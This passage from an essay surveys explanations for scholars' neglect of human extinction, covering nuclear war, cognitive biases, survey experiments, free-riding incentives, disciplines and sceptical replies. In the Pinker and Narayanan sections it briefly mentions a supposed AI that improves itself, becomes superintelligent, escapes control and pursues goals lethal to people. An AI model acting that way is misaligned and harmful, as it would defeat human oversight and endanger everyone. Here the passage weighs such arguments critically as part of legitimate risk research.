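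The break-even probability depends heavily on the assumption that humanity would otherwise last ten million years. If humanity faced a 1 percent chance of extinction from other causes every century, it would last about 100 more centuries on average. The expected number of future people would then be about 500 billion, a thousandth of Sagan's total, and the break-even probability would rise from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. The more dangerous the rest of the future is, the less there is to lose in a nuclear war. The invented chances used above to illustrate Schell's argument imply a 1 in 100 chance of extinction once a war has started, which is higher than either break-even probability.

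Sagan's multiplication counts people who are never born as victims, but not everyone agrees that they have lost anything. Nye objects to adding up the interests of "centuries of unknown people", since nobody can know what they would value. Sagan also mentioned the loss of culture and science, and of the significance of our ancestors' lives, which contributed to their descendants' future. These losses are harder to measure, but they don't depend on whether people who are never conceived count as victims.

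A small risk can also add up if people keep running it. Nye discusses the claim that a 1 percent chance of nuclear war every 40 years becomes a near certainty after 8,000 years. (He gives 99 percent, but for independent periods the answer is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent.) He replies that the periods are not independent, because leaders learn. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened them, so war was less likely in 1963. This is a good reply to any claim that war is inevitable, but it does not show that the total risk is small, because fear can fade and leaders can learn the wrong lesson.

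Schell's conclusion that people should treat extinction as a practical danger requires only a very large loss, not an infinite one, and a probability that is not negligible. It therefore depends mainly on his first two steps, about the limits of science and the effects of a nuclear war.

### Extinction before the bomb

Anders claimed that before nuclear weapons hardly anyone had considered a danger to all of humanity. The exceptions he named were a few scientific philosophers who toyed with ideas such as the death of the sun, and a minority of Christians who expected the world to end at any moment. Schell likewise wrote that no earlier generation had asked what the unborn mean to us. Historians have since shown that the idea of human extinction is much older than the bomb.

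*How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (Moynihan, 2020) traces today's work on extinction back more than two centuries. In his book *X-Risk*, Thomas Moynihan presents extinction as a thoroughly modern idea, not religious apocalypse in secular form. A religious apocalypse usually leaves someone to judge or be saved. In *Humanity's Uncertain Future*, an interview with the FUTURES Podcast, Moynihan called extinction "the end of all history", with nobody left to look back and regret the mistakes. Mary Shelley imagined something close to this in *The Last Man* (1826), a novel in which a plague destroys humanity.

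*Human Extinction* (Torres, 2024) starts with the Greek philosophers before Socrates and organises the history by "existential moods", the prevailing attitudes towards humanity's possible end in different periods. Torres dates the first great change to the 1850s, whereas Moynihan dates it to the Enlightenment. Physicists had concluded that usable energy runs down, which implied that the Earth would eventually become too cold for life. For the first time, well-established science gave a reason why humanity could not last forever.

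The two historians differ over what counts as the beginning. Moynihan looks for when thinkers understood that nature does not guarantee human survival, and Torres for when science supplied a credible way for humanity to end. In the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Elites Against Extinction* (2021), Tyler Harper criticises Moynihan for treating the discovery of extinction as the ultimate triumph of Enlightenment rationalism, and for ending up with Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for new technology. Torres's history of moods is less open to this charge, because a change of mood need not be progress.

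On either account, people could think about extinction long before 1945, but governments could do nothing about a cause such as the death of the sun. The bomb made extinction something that humans might cause within the lifetime of people already alive, and that they could choose to prevent.

People had been worrying about nuclear extinction for a generation before scientists widely accepted that a sudden natural catastrophe could wipe out a dominant group of animals. They accepted this only after 1980, when evidence emerged that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. Torres's chapters follow the same order, with "The Invention of Omnicide", about humanity's power to kill itself, coming before "Nature Wants to Kill Us".

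The absence-of-threat explanation fits the history before 1945 fairly well, because people had the idea of extinction but no urgent reason to study it. It fits the decades after less well, because by then there was an urgent reason and eminent people said so.

### Peoples who had already lost their worlds

One objection to dating human-made extinction risk from 1945 is that humans could already destroy a people's whole world, and had done so many times. European conquest and the diseases that came with it destroyed whole societies in the Americas, along with their languages and religions.

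Schell records that fallout from the Bikini test came down on Marshall Islanders. The 1955 manifesto relied on that test and mentioned the Japanese fishermen it contaminated, but not the islanders.

Anders's essay contains the reply that earlier disasters had destroyed "merely" people, cities, empires or cultures, and that mankind had always survived. The quotation marks are his, so he knew how the word would sound. His point was that extinction is a different kind of loss, because after even the worst of those disasters, people elsewhere could remember the dead and their children could repopulate the land.

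The reply is a sound defence of the definition, since no conquest before 1945 could have killed everyone, but a weaker account of why extinction matters. Anders feared that nobody would remember the dead, and Schell feared the end of a common world that joins the living to their ancestors and descendants. A people can suffer both losses while the rest of humanity survives. Even outsiders who know that the people existed may remember very little of what its members cared about.

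## The view that minds, incentives and disciplines cause the neglect

If Martin is right that decades of fear about nuclear war produced no detailed scientific argument about extinction before 1982, the lack of research needs another explanation. A third group of writers argues that research would stay scarce even if the danger were real, because of how people think, the incentives of governments and voters, and how universities divide up knowledge.

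*Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (Matheny, 2007) lists several possible causes of the neglect. People may be badly equipped to recognise or plan for extinction risks. They have trouble grasping very large losses and very small probabilities, and estimating the chance of events that are rare or have never happened. Policymakers may not plan beyond the current administration, risk assessments seldom count future generations, and people may discount future lives without good reason. Someone who pays to reduce the risk also gets no perceptible benefit. All of these causes are plausible, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

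### Minds

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2008) collected experiments on errors of judgement that might apply to extinction. He noted that no experiments had yet dealt with extinction itself, so he extrapolated from studies of floods, birds and smoke.

People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. In one study, people thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. People living on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they have experienced as the worst possible, and they turn down flood insurance even when it is heavily subsidised. Nobody can recall an example of human extinction. Someone who reasons like the flood-plain residents might treat the Second World War as the worst possible disaster, though it killed about 60 million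 people, less than 1 percent of the number alive today. The legal scholar Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, calls this the "unavailability heuristic".

People's concern also does not rise in proportion to the number of victims. Researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. In a study of chlorinated drinking water, people would pay only four times as much to avoid a risk of death 600 times as high.

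Some psychologists think people's concern about deaths grows roughly logarithmically, so every tenfold increase in deaths adds the same amount of concern. Going from 1 death to 10 then adds as much concern as going from 800 million to 8 billion. On this scale, the deaths of 99 percent of 8 billion people would score log₁₀(7.92 billion), or 9.899, while the deaths of all 8 billion would score 9.903, only 0.04 percent higher. Anyone who felt this way would be barely more concerned about extinction than about near-extinction.

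The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton described a different kind of numbness. In 1962 he interviewed Hiroshima survivors and found that many had stopped feeling anything while surrounded by the dead and dying. He called this "psychic numbing", and later argued that people who live under the threat of nuclear war also shut out their feelings about it. Anders thought the imagination fails when the numbers get too big, which is closer to the logarithmic account. If the problem is scale, a good comparison might help people grasp the danger, but if people are protecting themselves from distress, a more vivid description might make them withdraw further. Lifton's original evidence came from survivors of an atomic bombing, so it is rather indirect evidence of why academics chose to research other topics.

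Yudkowsky also suggests that people fail to act because nobody else is acting. In one experiment, smoke began to enter a room where subjects were waiting. Subjects who were alone reported it 75 percent of the time, and groups of three reported it 38 percent of the time. When a subject sat with two people who had secretly agreed to ignore the smoke, the figure fell to 10 percent. Each person looks around for signs of alarm while trying to appear calm, so everyone sees calm faces. Scholars might likewise judge whether extinction is a serious subject by checking whether their colleagues work on it. But the analogy is imperfect, since academics can make their names by being the first to take up a neglected problem.

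Overconfidence among experts seems more relevant to the absence-of-threat explanation. In one study, people gave ranges that they were 98 percent sure contained the answers to general-knowledge questions, but 426 of 1,000 answers fell outside them. In another, seven geotechnical engineers estimated how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the true height, and all seven missed. The designers of the 1954 nuclear test at Bikini expected it to release between four and eight megatons, but it released 15 because of a reaction they had overlooked in one of the materials. If experts dismissed a risk of extinction because they were overconfident, then psychology partly caused the lack of a credible threat, and the two explanations overlap.

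Some biases may instead lead people to overestimate the risk of extinction. The study that found people underrating disease also found that they greatly overrated rare causes of death. Added detail can also make a story seem more likely, even though it should make the story seem less likely. In the early 1980s, one group of professional forecasters gave a higher probability to the combination of a Russian invasion of Poland and a break in diplomatic relations between the superpowers than another group gave to a break in relations alone. The same mistake could make a detailed story about the end of humanity seem more likely than it is.

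People who worry about extinction can also err towards alarm. According to Sandman (2016), a Global Priorities Project report said that the Stern Review, a British study of the economics of climate change, had "suggested" a 0.1 percent chance of human extinction each year, which would come to almost 10 percent over a century. The Stern Review had used the number only as a hypothetical, and the project later published a correction.

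Yudkowsky warns readers against using his catalogue of biases to attack opponents in an argument. He asks, "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" Biases can explain why people might have missed a threat, but they aren't evidence that the threat existed.

### Testing Parfit's prediction

Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99 percent of people than between that war and one that kills everyone. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* with 2,507 participants drawn from the British public, the American public and Oxford students.

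Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that immediately kills everyone. The researchers wrote "no catastrophe" rather than "peace" because "peace" has pleasant associations, and they didn't mention nuclear war because they saw no need to specify a cause. They lowered Parfit's 99 percent to 80 to make recovery more plausible. Most people gave the expected ranking. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying, or between 80 percent and everyone dying. Anyone who chose the second counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

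The researchers randomly assigned some participants to other versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe sterilised people but killed nobody. In a third, participants read that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future, but could not recover from the larger one. In the "utopia" version, they read that, unless everyone died, people would eventually live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression. The researchers also recruited a separate group of people who said that reducing existential risk was their most important cause.

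The table gives the share of those with the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad:

| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

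Parfit was right about most people. Schubert and colleagues think that people focus on the immediate victims and forget about the long term. The zebra and sterilisation versions support the first claim, since people cared more about the survival of the species when they had fewer human deaths to think about (although the American result for sterilisation could be due to chance). The reminder supports the second, since it roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, even though it told people nothing they could not have worked out for themselves. In a blog post about the study, Schubert concluded that lay views on the subject may be relatively unstable.

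The utopia result is harder to interpret, because people in that version are told that the future will be wonderful, which nobody knows. Someone who changes their answer may just be responding to better prospects. Choosing the first difference isn't necessarily a mistake either. People who believe that extinction harms only those it kills, and not those who would never be born, ought to choose it, since killing 80 percent of people is worse than killing the remaining 20 percent.

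The findings could explain why people don't single out extinction from other enormous catastrophes, but not why people would neglect enormous catastrophes in general, because the same participants thought it terrible for 80 percent of humanity to die. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, 78 percent called extinction bad, and on average they thought funding work to prevent it was more important than funding other areas of government such as education and health care.

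Schubert and colleagues suggest that finding extinction uniquely bad may be a key motive for people who devote themselves to preventing it. The 86 percent in the last column fits this, but it comes from only 28 people, recruited through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and related social media groups. Members of these groups often read Parfit or writers he influenced, so some may have acquired the belief after they joined.

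### A 5 percent chance and a middling priority

Many people think human extinction is possible, so disbelief probably doesn't explain why they ignore it. For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans in 2022 how likely extinction was in the next 100 years, and how likely it would have to be this century to become the very highest priority of governments and society. The median answers were 5 percent and 30 percent. In China, 143 people gave median answers of 15 percent and 40 percent in 2023. About 71 percent of the Americans and 64 percent of the Chinese said the probability would have to be higher than their own estimate for extinction to become the highest priority.

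A second American group ranked eight social issues. On average, its members put reducing the risk of extinction sixth, below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but above transport and car crashes.

A 5 percent chance this century of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, or 4 million a year. That is several times the number of people who die on the world's roads each year, so it makes sense that participants ranked extinction above car crashes. But disease kills tens of millions of people a year, so someone who counts only people alive today can put health care first without getting the arithmetic wrong. Ranking extinction below homelessness is harder to defend on the numbers, but participants may have thought that governments know how to build houses and don't know how to prevent extinction.

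Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, they asked half to first consider a risk to a single city of a million people, to make the size of a risk to everyone more obvious. This lowered the median probability this group required from 20 percent to 9.5 percent. But when participants were asked to divide limited resources between extinction and five other issues, the two halves hardly differed.

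In another experiment, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. The training lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 percent to 5 percent, which suggests that such estimates are fragile. It changed neither the required probability nor the priority they gave to extinction. Coleman and colleagues think people's priorities may be relatively fixed and depend little on their stated beliefs about risk.

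This is a problem for the absence-of-threat explanation, because these people believed there was a threat and still did not put it first. But "neglect" is too strong a word for their attitude. When asked about extinction on its own, 63 percent of the Americans agreed that reducing the risk *should* be society's very highest priority. The median participant thought the world spends 2 percent of its income on reducing the risk and should spend 11 percent. Even 2 percent is roughly what the world spends on its armed forces. People who believe that so much is already being spent may reasonably feel that somebody is dealing with the problem.

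### From the public to researchers

None of these participants was deciding what to research. A survey of the public in the 2020s can't show what physicists believed in 1960, or why an ecologist interested in extinction wrote about something else.

The Oxford students are a slightly better proxy for academics than the public is. They were more likely than the public to find extinction uniquely bad, but most still did not. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also somewhat more likely to find it uniquely bad. If academics are more reflective than average, the bias should be weaker among them. Wiener argues that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, whereas the public often worries more about dangers people have experienced.

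Specialists in extinction risk and the public may not differ much in how likely they think extinction is. Coleman and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 specialists gave a median 6 percent chance of extinction this century, close to the American public's 5 percent. The specialists differ from the public in the priority they give extinction. Because they chose to work on it, they too are a poor guide to the academics who didn't.

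Public opinion could still affect research through funding, but the people in these surveys wanted the world to spend several times more on preventing extinction than they thought it was spending. If governments had followed their wishes, researchers would have had plenty of money. Something must therefore keep institutions from funding what people say they want.

### Incentives

Preventing extinction is a global public good. If one country prevents it, everyone benefits, and nobody can exclude the countries that did not contribute. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for others to pay.

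Suppose a project costs *C* and produces a total benefit *B* for the world, of which one country receives a share *s*. The world as a whole gains if *B* is greater than *C*. But a country that considers only its own interests will pay for the project alone only if

*s* × *B* > *C*, or *B* > *C* / *s*

A country that receives 4 percent of a project's benefit gains from funding it only if the benefit to the world exceeds 25 times the cost (1/0.04). If the project costs $1 billion and is worth $10 billion to the world, the country would spend $1 billion to receive $400 million. It would decline, and the world would lose a net gain of $9 billion.

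Future generations make the gap wider. The economist and politician Andrew Leigh points out, in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture, that people who don't yet exist cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue. If only a fraction *f* of the benefit goes to people alive today, and the government ignores everyone else, the condition becomes

*B* > *C* / (*s* × *f*)

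If 1 percent of the benefit goes to the living, the benefit has to be 2,500 times the cost. On Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion future people, the 8 billion alive today are about one in 62,500 of those with something at stake, and the multiple rises to about 1.6 million. (This counts each future life as equal to a present one, which is controversial.)

Discounting makes future people count for even less. Leigh notes that economists usually discount the future at 3 to 5 percent a year, which makes sense for money but has strange results for lives. At 5 percent, one life today is worth as much as about 39 billion lives in 500 years (1.05^500). At 3 percent, it is worth as much as about 2.6 million.

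Politicians also get little credit for prevention, because when it succeeds nothing happens. Leigh's example is COVID-19. Despite the warnings from SARS, MERS and Ebola, many rich countries still lacked enough protective equipment and testing capacity in early 2020. Experts had predicted a pandemic and every government could expect to face one, so this is good evidence that incentives can lead governments to neglect a real threat. The incentive to prevent extinction is even weaker, because no government would survive to be blamed for failing.

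Wiener's title refers to the "tragedy of the commons", in which people who share a resource, such as a fishery, each take too much and ruin it. Communities sometimes solve such problems because they see the catch shrinking and learn to cooperate. People can't learn this way from rare catastrophes, and nobody would be left to learn from one that killed everyone. Wiener argues that this inability to learn from experience, more than uncertainty, is the best reason for taking precautions. The threat of legal punishment doesn't help much either if the disaster would also destroy the courts.

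Free-riding can explain why countries spend too little on protection, but it is a less convincing explanation for why they spend almost nothing. Leigh cites an analysis of existential risk from AI by the economist Charles Jones, in which spending 1 percent of GDP a year can be worthwhile even for people who care nothing about future generations. In Jones's baseline case for such people, the figure is above 8 percent. If protection is worth that much to the living, a self-interested country should find at least a few projects whose benefits exceed 25 times their cost, because the first measures against a neglected danger are often the cheapest and most effective.

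The argument also applies better to prevention than to research. Bunkers, disarmament and secure laboratories cost a great deal, but employing a few dozen academics does not. Their findings would be a public good, but so are findings about black holes and early Christian manuscripts, and universities support many people who study those. Leigh tries to extend the argument to attention. A voter who spends months learning about extinction gains almost nothing, because one vote has so little influence. That may be true of voters, but academics get salaries and reputations for studying things that are of no practical use to them. Explaining why they avoided studying extinction requires looking at what their disciplines reward.

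### Disciplines

Critch and Krueger gave four reasons why computer scientists had written so little about existential risk from AI by 2020:

1. Human survival involves a great many people, present and future, which makes it a difficult goal for any single researcher to pursue.
2. Computer science had no culture of discussing the possible harms of new technology in published papers.
3. Most work that might help humanity survive also applies to smaller problems of safety and ethics, so researchers explain it in terms of those problems.
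4. The idea of AI as a threat to humanity first became popular through science fiction, and sensational media reports put some academics off.

They support the second reason with a 2018 appeal by Brent Hecht and other computer scientists, who complained that their field looked at its own work through "rose-colored glasses". Hecht and his colleagues compared this to a medical profession that wrote about the benefits of treatments but never their side effects. They wanted peer reviewers to require every paper to discuss its likely negative effects as well as its positive ones.

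If scholars neglected nuclear extinction, it wasn't because physics lacked a tradition of talking about harm. Physicists had been warning the world about their own invention since the 1940s, and several signed the 1955 manifesto.

The third reason implies that extinction is somewhat less neglected than it appears, because some relevant work isn't labelled as extinction research. An engineer who works out how to shut down a malfunctioning robot may contribute to human survival without using the word "extinction". The same could be true of a virologist or an expert on arms control. But extinction raises some questions that smaller disasters don't, such as whether the last few thousand survivors could feed themselves and have enough children, and researchers have to study those questions deliberately to answer them.

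Some anecdotal evidence suggests that an association with science fiction taints the subject. When Schneier (2008), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, drew attention to Matheny's paper on his security blog, one reader called it vacuous and asked whether we should also worry about fleets of homicidal aliens. Another stopped reading at the suggestion that a physics experiment could go wrong. These were blog commenters, and journal editors or hiring committees may not have felt the same way. Some readers also made the serious objections that the paper relied on probabilities with no data behind them, and that a large enough loss can justify almost any precaution, which is much the same difficulty that Schell's argument faces.

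The lack of data may be a bigger obstacle than embarrassment. Academics need methods that their colleagues accept, and most methods need repeated events. In economics, for example, a research summary from the American Economic Association explains that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works for projects too small to affect the whole economy, but policies to avert major catastrophes can affect it, so economists can't assess them one at a time. The American judge Richard Posner did apply cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes in a 2004 book. He had to go outside his own field to write about asteroids, particle accelerators, bioterrorism and climate change, all of which he argued deserved more thought than they were getting.

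Assessing a hazard may take more than expertise in that hazard. Yudkowsky argues that a committee on a possible physics disaster needs someone who knows how confident experts go wrong, as well as physicists, and that ideally one person would have both kinds of knowledge. Universities that hire physicists and psychologists into separate departments are unlikely to produce many such people.

### The test of climate change

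These causes do not seem to be enough on their own to produce neglect, because climate change shares them and has been studied extensively. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, and its reports draw on tens of thousands of studies. Schubert and colleagues cite research showing that people discount climate change's future effects, reason about its severity in biased ways and regard it as psychologically distant. A stable climate is a global public good, and a country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost and receives a small share of the benefit. Many of the people who will suffer most are not yet born. The subject also crosses disciplines, from ocean chemistry to economics.

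Free-riding, discounting and future people's lack of a voice can't by themselves explain why scholars have studied extinction much less than climate change, because all three apply to both, although they may still contribute. Countries have been slow to cut emissions, as the theory predicts, but incentives that hold back action need not hold back research, and the neglect in question is a neglect of research.

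That leaves the differences between climate change and human extinction as subjects of study. Climate scientists have thermometer records, ice cores and a process they can watch as it happens. They could also begin in existing departments of meteorology and oceanography, with methods their colleagues already trusted. Researchers of human extinction have no comparable records and had no existing department to start in. Even in the well-funded field of climate research, scholars have paid less attention to the most extreme warming, which suggests that something discourages them from studying the worst cases.

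Asteroids provide a second comparison. Astronomers have studied dangerous asteroids, although biases, free-riding and embarrassment should have deterred them, because large impacts are extremely rare, detecting them is a global public good, and Hollywood has made films about them. Astronomers were already cataloguing objects in the sky, and could look for dangerous ones with the telescopes and methods they had. Leigh says the risk from asteroids has fallen in recent decades because astronomers have become better at detecting them. This suggests that a hazard with its own discipline can get studied despite everything else on Matheny's list.

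Human psychology and the logic of free-riding also cannot by themselves explain why research on extinction has grown rapidly over the past two decades. Neither has changed noticeably since 1955, so if they alone caused the neglect, it would have continued at about the same rate. Changes in disciplines, institutions, funding or beliefs about technology are more likely causes of the growth, since they can happen within a few years.

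## The view that extinction gets as much study as it deserves

A neglected subject is one that scholars should have studied more, not just one they have studied little. Physicists rarely study perpetual-motion machines, but nobody calls the subject neglected, because physicists have good reason to leave it alone.

The absence-of-threat explanation also excuses scholars who paid little attention to extinction before advanced AI, but it implies that scholars should pay it more attention now. Sceptics know about AI but still think extinction deserves only modest attention, especially as other fields study many of the component risks under other names. None of them has tried to work out how many researchers the subject should have, so the case for a small field rests on arguments they made about government policy, charity and public debate.

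### Numbers without evidence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nobody can estimate the probability of extinction from AI well enough to guide policy. In their 2024 newsletter essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider how a forecaster might justify such an estimate to a sceptic. An insurer can justify an estimate of a driver's risk by pointing to past accidents among similar drivers. To estimate the risk from AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

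A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them how often large ones occur, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No theory of technology or politics is nearly as reliable.

The forecaster's last resort is a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor have an ingenious reply to this. Imagine two forecasters who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousand times. Their scores differ only on the rare events, and only slightly even there. If the lowest probability the second forecaster will give is ε, the average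 difference under a standard scoring rule is roughly ε². Luck makes the average score over *N* forecasts vary by about √(0.1/*N*). The difference becomes visible only when the effect of luck is much smaller than ε², so

*N* must be around 1/ε⁴

If ε is 0.01, that is 100 million forecasts. So we can't tell from someone's excellent record of forecasting elections whether they exaggerate tiny risks. This helps explain how, in one tournament, the more worried AI experts and the less worried forecasting specialists could differ at least a hundredfold in their estimates of the probability of extinction from AI.

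The argument is weaker for nuclear war, because smoke cools the Earth according to physical laws, even if the decision to fire is political. The argument is also about policy. Narayanan and Kapoor object to states restricting people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't object to academics forecasting extinction, and a research grant doesn't restrict anyone's freedom.

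Aryeh Englander, a reader commenting on the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, replied that uncertainty can support either side of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor also claimed that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a confident statement about something they say nobody can measure. Their later work compares AI to electricity and rejects treating AI as "a separate species", according to the Berkman Klein Center (2025). They are not complacent about AI, which Narayanan called "a technology to be taken seriously" in an interview with Persuasion (2026).

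### False alarms

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks people have predicted doom too often. In a 2018 essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, he recalls the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because old programs stored years as two digits. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs. Very little went wrong, even in countries and small businesses that had not prepared. Predictions of mass starvation and exhausted resources also proved wrong.

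These failures are decent evidence that people who predict disasters tend to exaggerate. Failed predictions of extinction are much weaker evidence because of a selection effect. Nobody would be alive to look back on a correct one, so survivors would find only false alarms whether the risk had been tiny or large. Predictions of famine don't have this problem, since famines leave people to record them.

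Pinker also argues that technology has made this era "uniquely safe", because we may be able to protect ourselves from asteroids and supervolcanoes, as our ancestors could not. But the record of human survival suggests that the natural risk of extinction was no more than about 1 in 870 a century. If so, removing all of it would offset a new technological risk no larger than that.

Pinker compared fears of extinction from AI to the Y2K panic. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes his later complaint that people who hold these fears add one dubious assumption to another. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) examines each step of one such argument, in which AI rapidly improves itself, becomes superintelligent, and then pursues goals that are lethal to people. An argument with many steps is less likely to be right than it sounds, but even five steps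 with an even chance each give a 1 in 32, or about 3 percent, chance of extinction, which would be alarming. Pinker's objection works only if at least one step is very unlikely, and AI has advanced too much since 2025 for evidence from that year to show this.

Pinker's better argument is that false alarms do harm. He blames fear of a mythical "missile gap" for the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and points out that the American government justified invading Iraq in 2003 by citing the possibility that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons. He also thinks a long list of exotic dangers distracts people from nuclear war and climate change, which he considers real and unsolved. These are good reasons not to exaggerate, but they don't justify doing less research, since better information about Soviet missiles and Iraqi weapons could have exposed both mistakes.

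### What a reduction in risk is worth

The philosopher David Thorstad grants his opponents most of their assumptions and argues that their conclusion doesn't follow. His *High risk, low reward* (2023) starts with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Suppose every century of human life is worth *v*, and every century carries the same chance *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

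*V* = *v*(1 − *r*) / *r*

The future is worth only four centuries of human life if the risk of extinction is 20 percent a century, and almost a thousand centuries if the risk is 0.1 percent.

Now suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f* and has no effect on later centuries. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, which is the value of the century itself plus the expected value of the future after it. The gain is therefore

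(*f* × *r*) × (*v* / *r*) = *f* × *v*

Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk was 20 percent or 2 percent. A higher risk means there is more to prevent but, as with Sagan's estimate, less of a future to save, and these two effects cancel out.

Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) uses similar reasoning against some famous estimates. Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. That reduction is larger than it sounds, because it applies to the total risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to fall to about 2 in a million per century.

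Thorstad also re-examines a proposal to spend $250 billion on preventing biological catastrophes. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie assumed that this would cut the risk by a hundredth of its level. If the risk is 2 percent a century, saving a year of life costs about 13 cents by their method. When Thorstad adds other dangers, bringing the total risk to 20 percent a century, the cost rises to about $50. If the money reduces the risk only in the present century, the cost rises to $250. His benchmark for good global health charities is about $100.

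The future may also hold fewer people than advocates assume. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only another 20 to 30 billion people will ever be born if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. Sagan's figure of 500 trillion is roughly 17,000 times the top of that range. But a fertility trend is unlikely to continue for centuries, and this one would end in extinction if it never reversed.

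The value of reducing extinction risk depends heavily on whether the risk will fall after this century. Many people who fear extinction believe humanity is passing through a "time of perils" and will be much safer afterwards. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and 1 in 10,000 in each later one. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 200 centuries of human life, compared with a tenth of a century in the simple model. Thorstad thinks there is little support for the belief in a time of perils. If he is right, pessimists about the present can't claim astronomical benefits from reducing the risk without being very optimistic about the distant future.

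That would still not show that extinction gets enough study. In Thorstad's calculations, a century with 10 billion people contains a trillion years of life. By the simple model, research that cut this century's risk by one part in a million would save a million years of life on average. If a year of life is worth $100, that would justify spending $100 million. Nobody knows whether $100 million of research would reduce the risk by that much, or at all. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk "may yet be valuable", though perhaps not astronomically so.

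### Small chances of large stakes

Some of Thorstad's critics think that even a little doubt about his assumptions makes the expected number of future people astronomical again. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, starts from the possibility of 10^52 people living very good lives. In *The nontrivial probability gambit* (2025), Thorstad quotes the general argument that a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. If you are 99 percent sure that 30 billion more people will be born, and give Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion the remaining 1 percent, the expected number is about 5 trillion. More than 99 percent of that total comes from Sagan's estimate, even though you think it is probably wrong.

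This is reasonable if there is some evidence for the unlikely estimate. If there isn't, anyone can win the argument by naming a bigger number. *Democratising Risk* describes Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for your wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but the reward is so large that it outweighs the wallet even after you multiply it by the tiny chance he is honest. Schell's argument had the same defect, with an infinite stake. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, adds that efforts to secure a long, happy future also make a long, miserable one more likely, so it isn't obvious that the large number should count in favour of survival.

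A 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction this century amounts to 800,000 expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive today, or 8,000 a year. Even without counting future generations, that seems enough to justify a small research field, though not one far larger than the study of common diseases.

### Harms that are already happening

In May 2023 a group of AI researchers and executives signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They thought most signatories believed runaway AI was still some way off, because anyone who thought current systems might kill everyone should be calling for their elimination. They argued that AI was already causing harm, and would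 worsen inequality and help governments and companies undermine freedom. They wanted extreme risks to be part of the conversation without dominating it.

AI has improved so much since then that the argument that the danger is far off is now weaker. The harms they listed still deserve study, but that is a reason to study extinction less only if work on those harms and work on extinction displace each other.

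For public concern, the evidence suggests that it doesn't. In a study of 10,800 people, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that warnings of catastrophe did not stop people from worrying about present problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked at the claim that talk of extinction had increased hype and investment in AI. They found no evidence for it and thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which is hardly neutral on the subject.)

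Neither paper settles whether extinction research takes talent and money from work on present harms. It could do so even if the public remained equally concerned about both, because a university job given to someone who studies extinction can't also go to someone who studies present harms.

### Uncertainty as a reason for research

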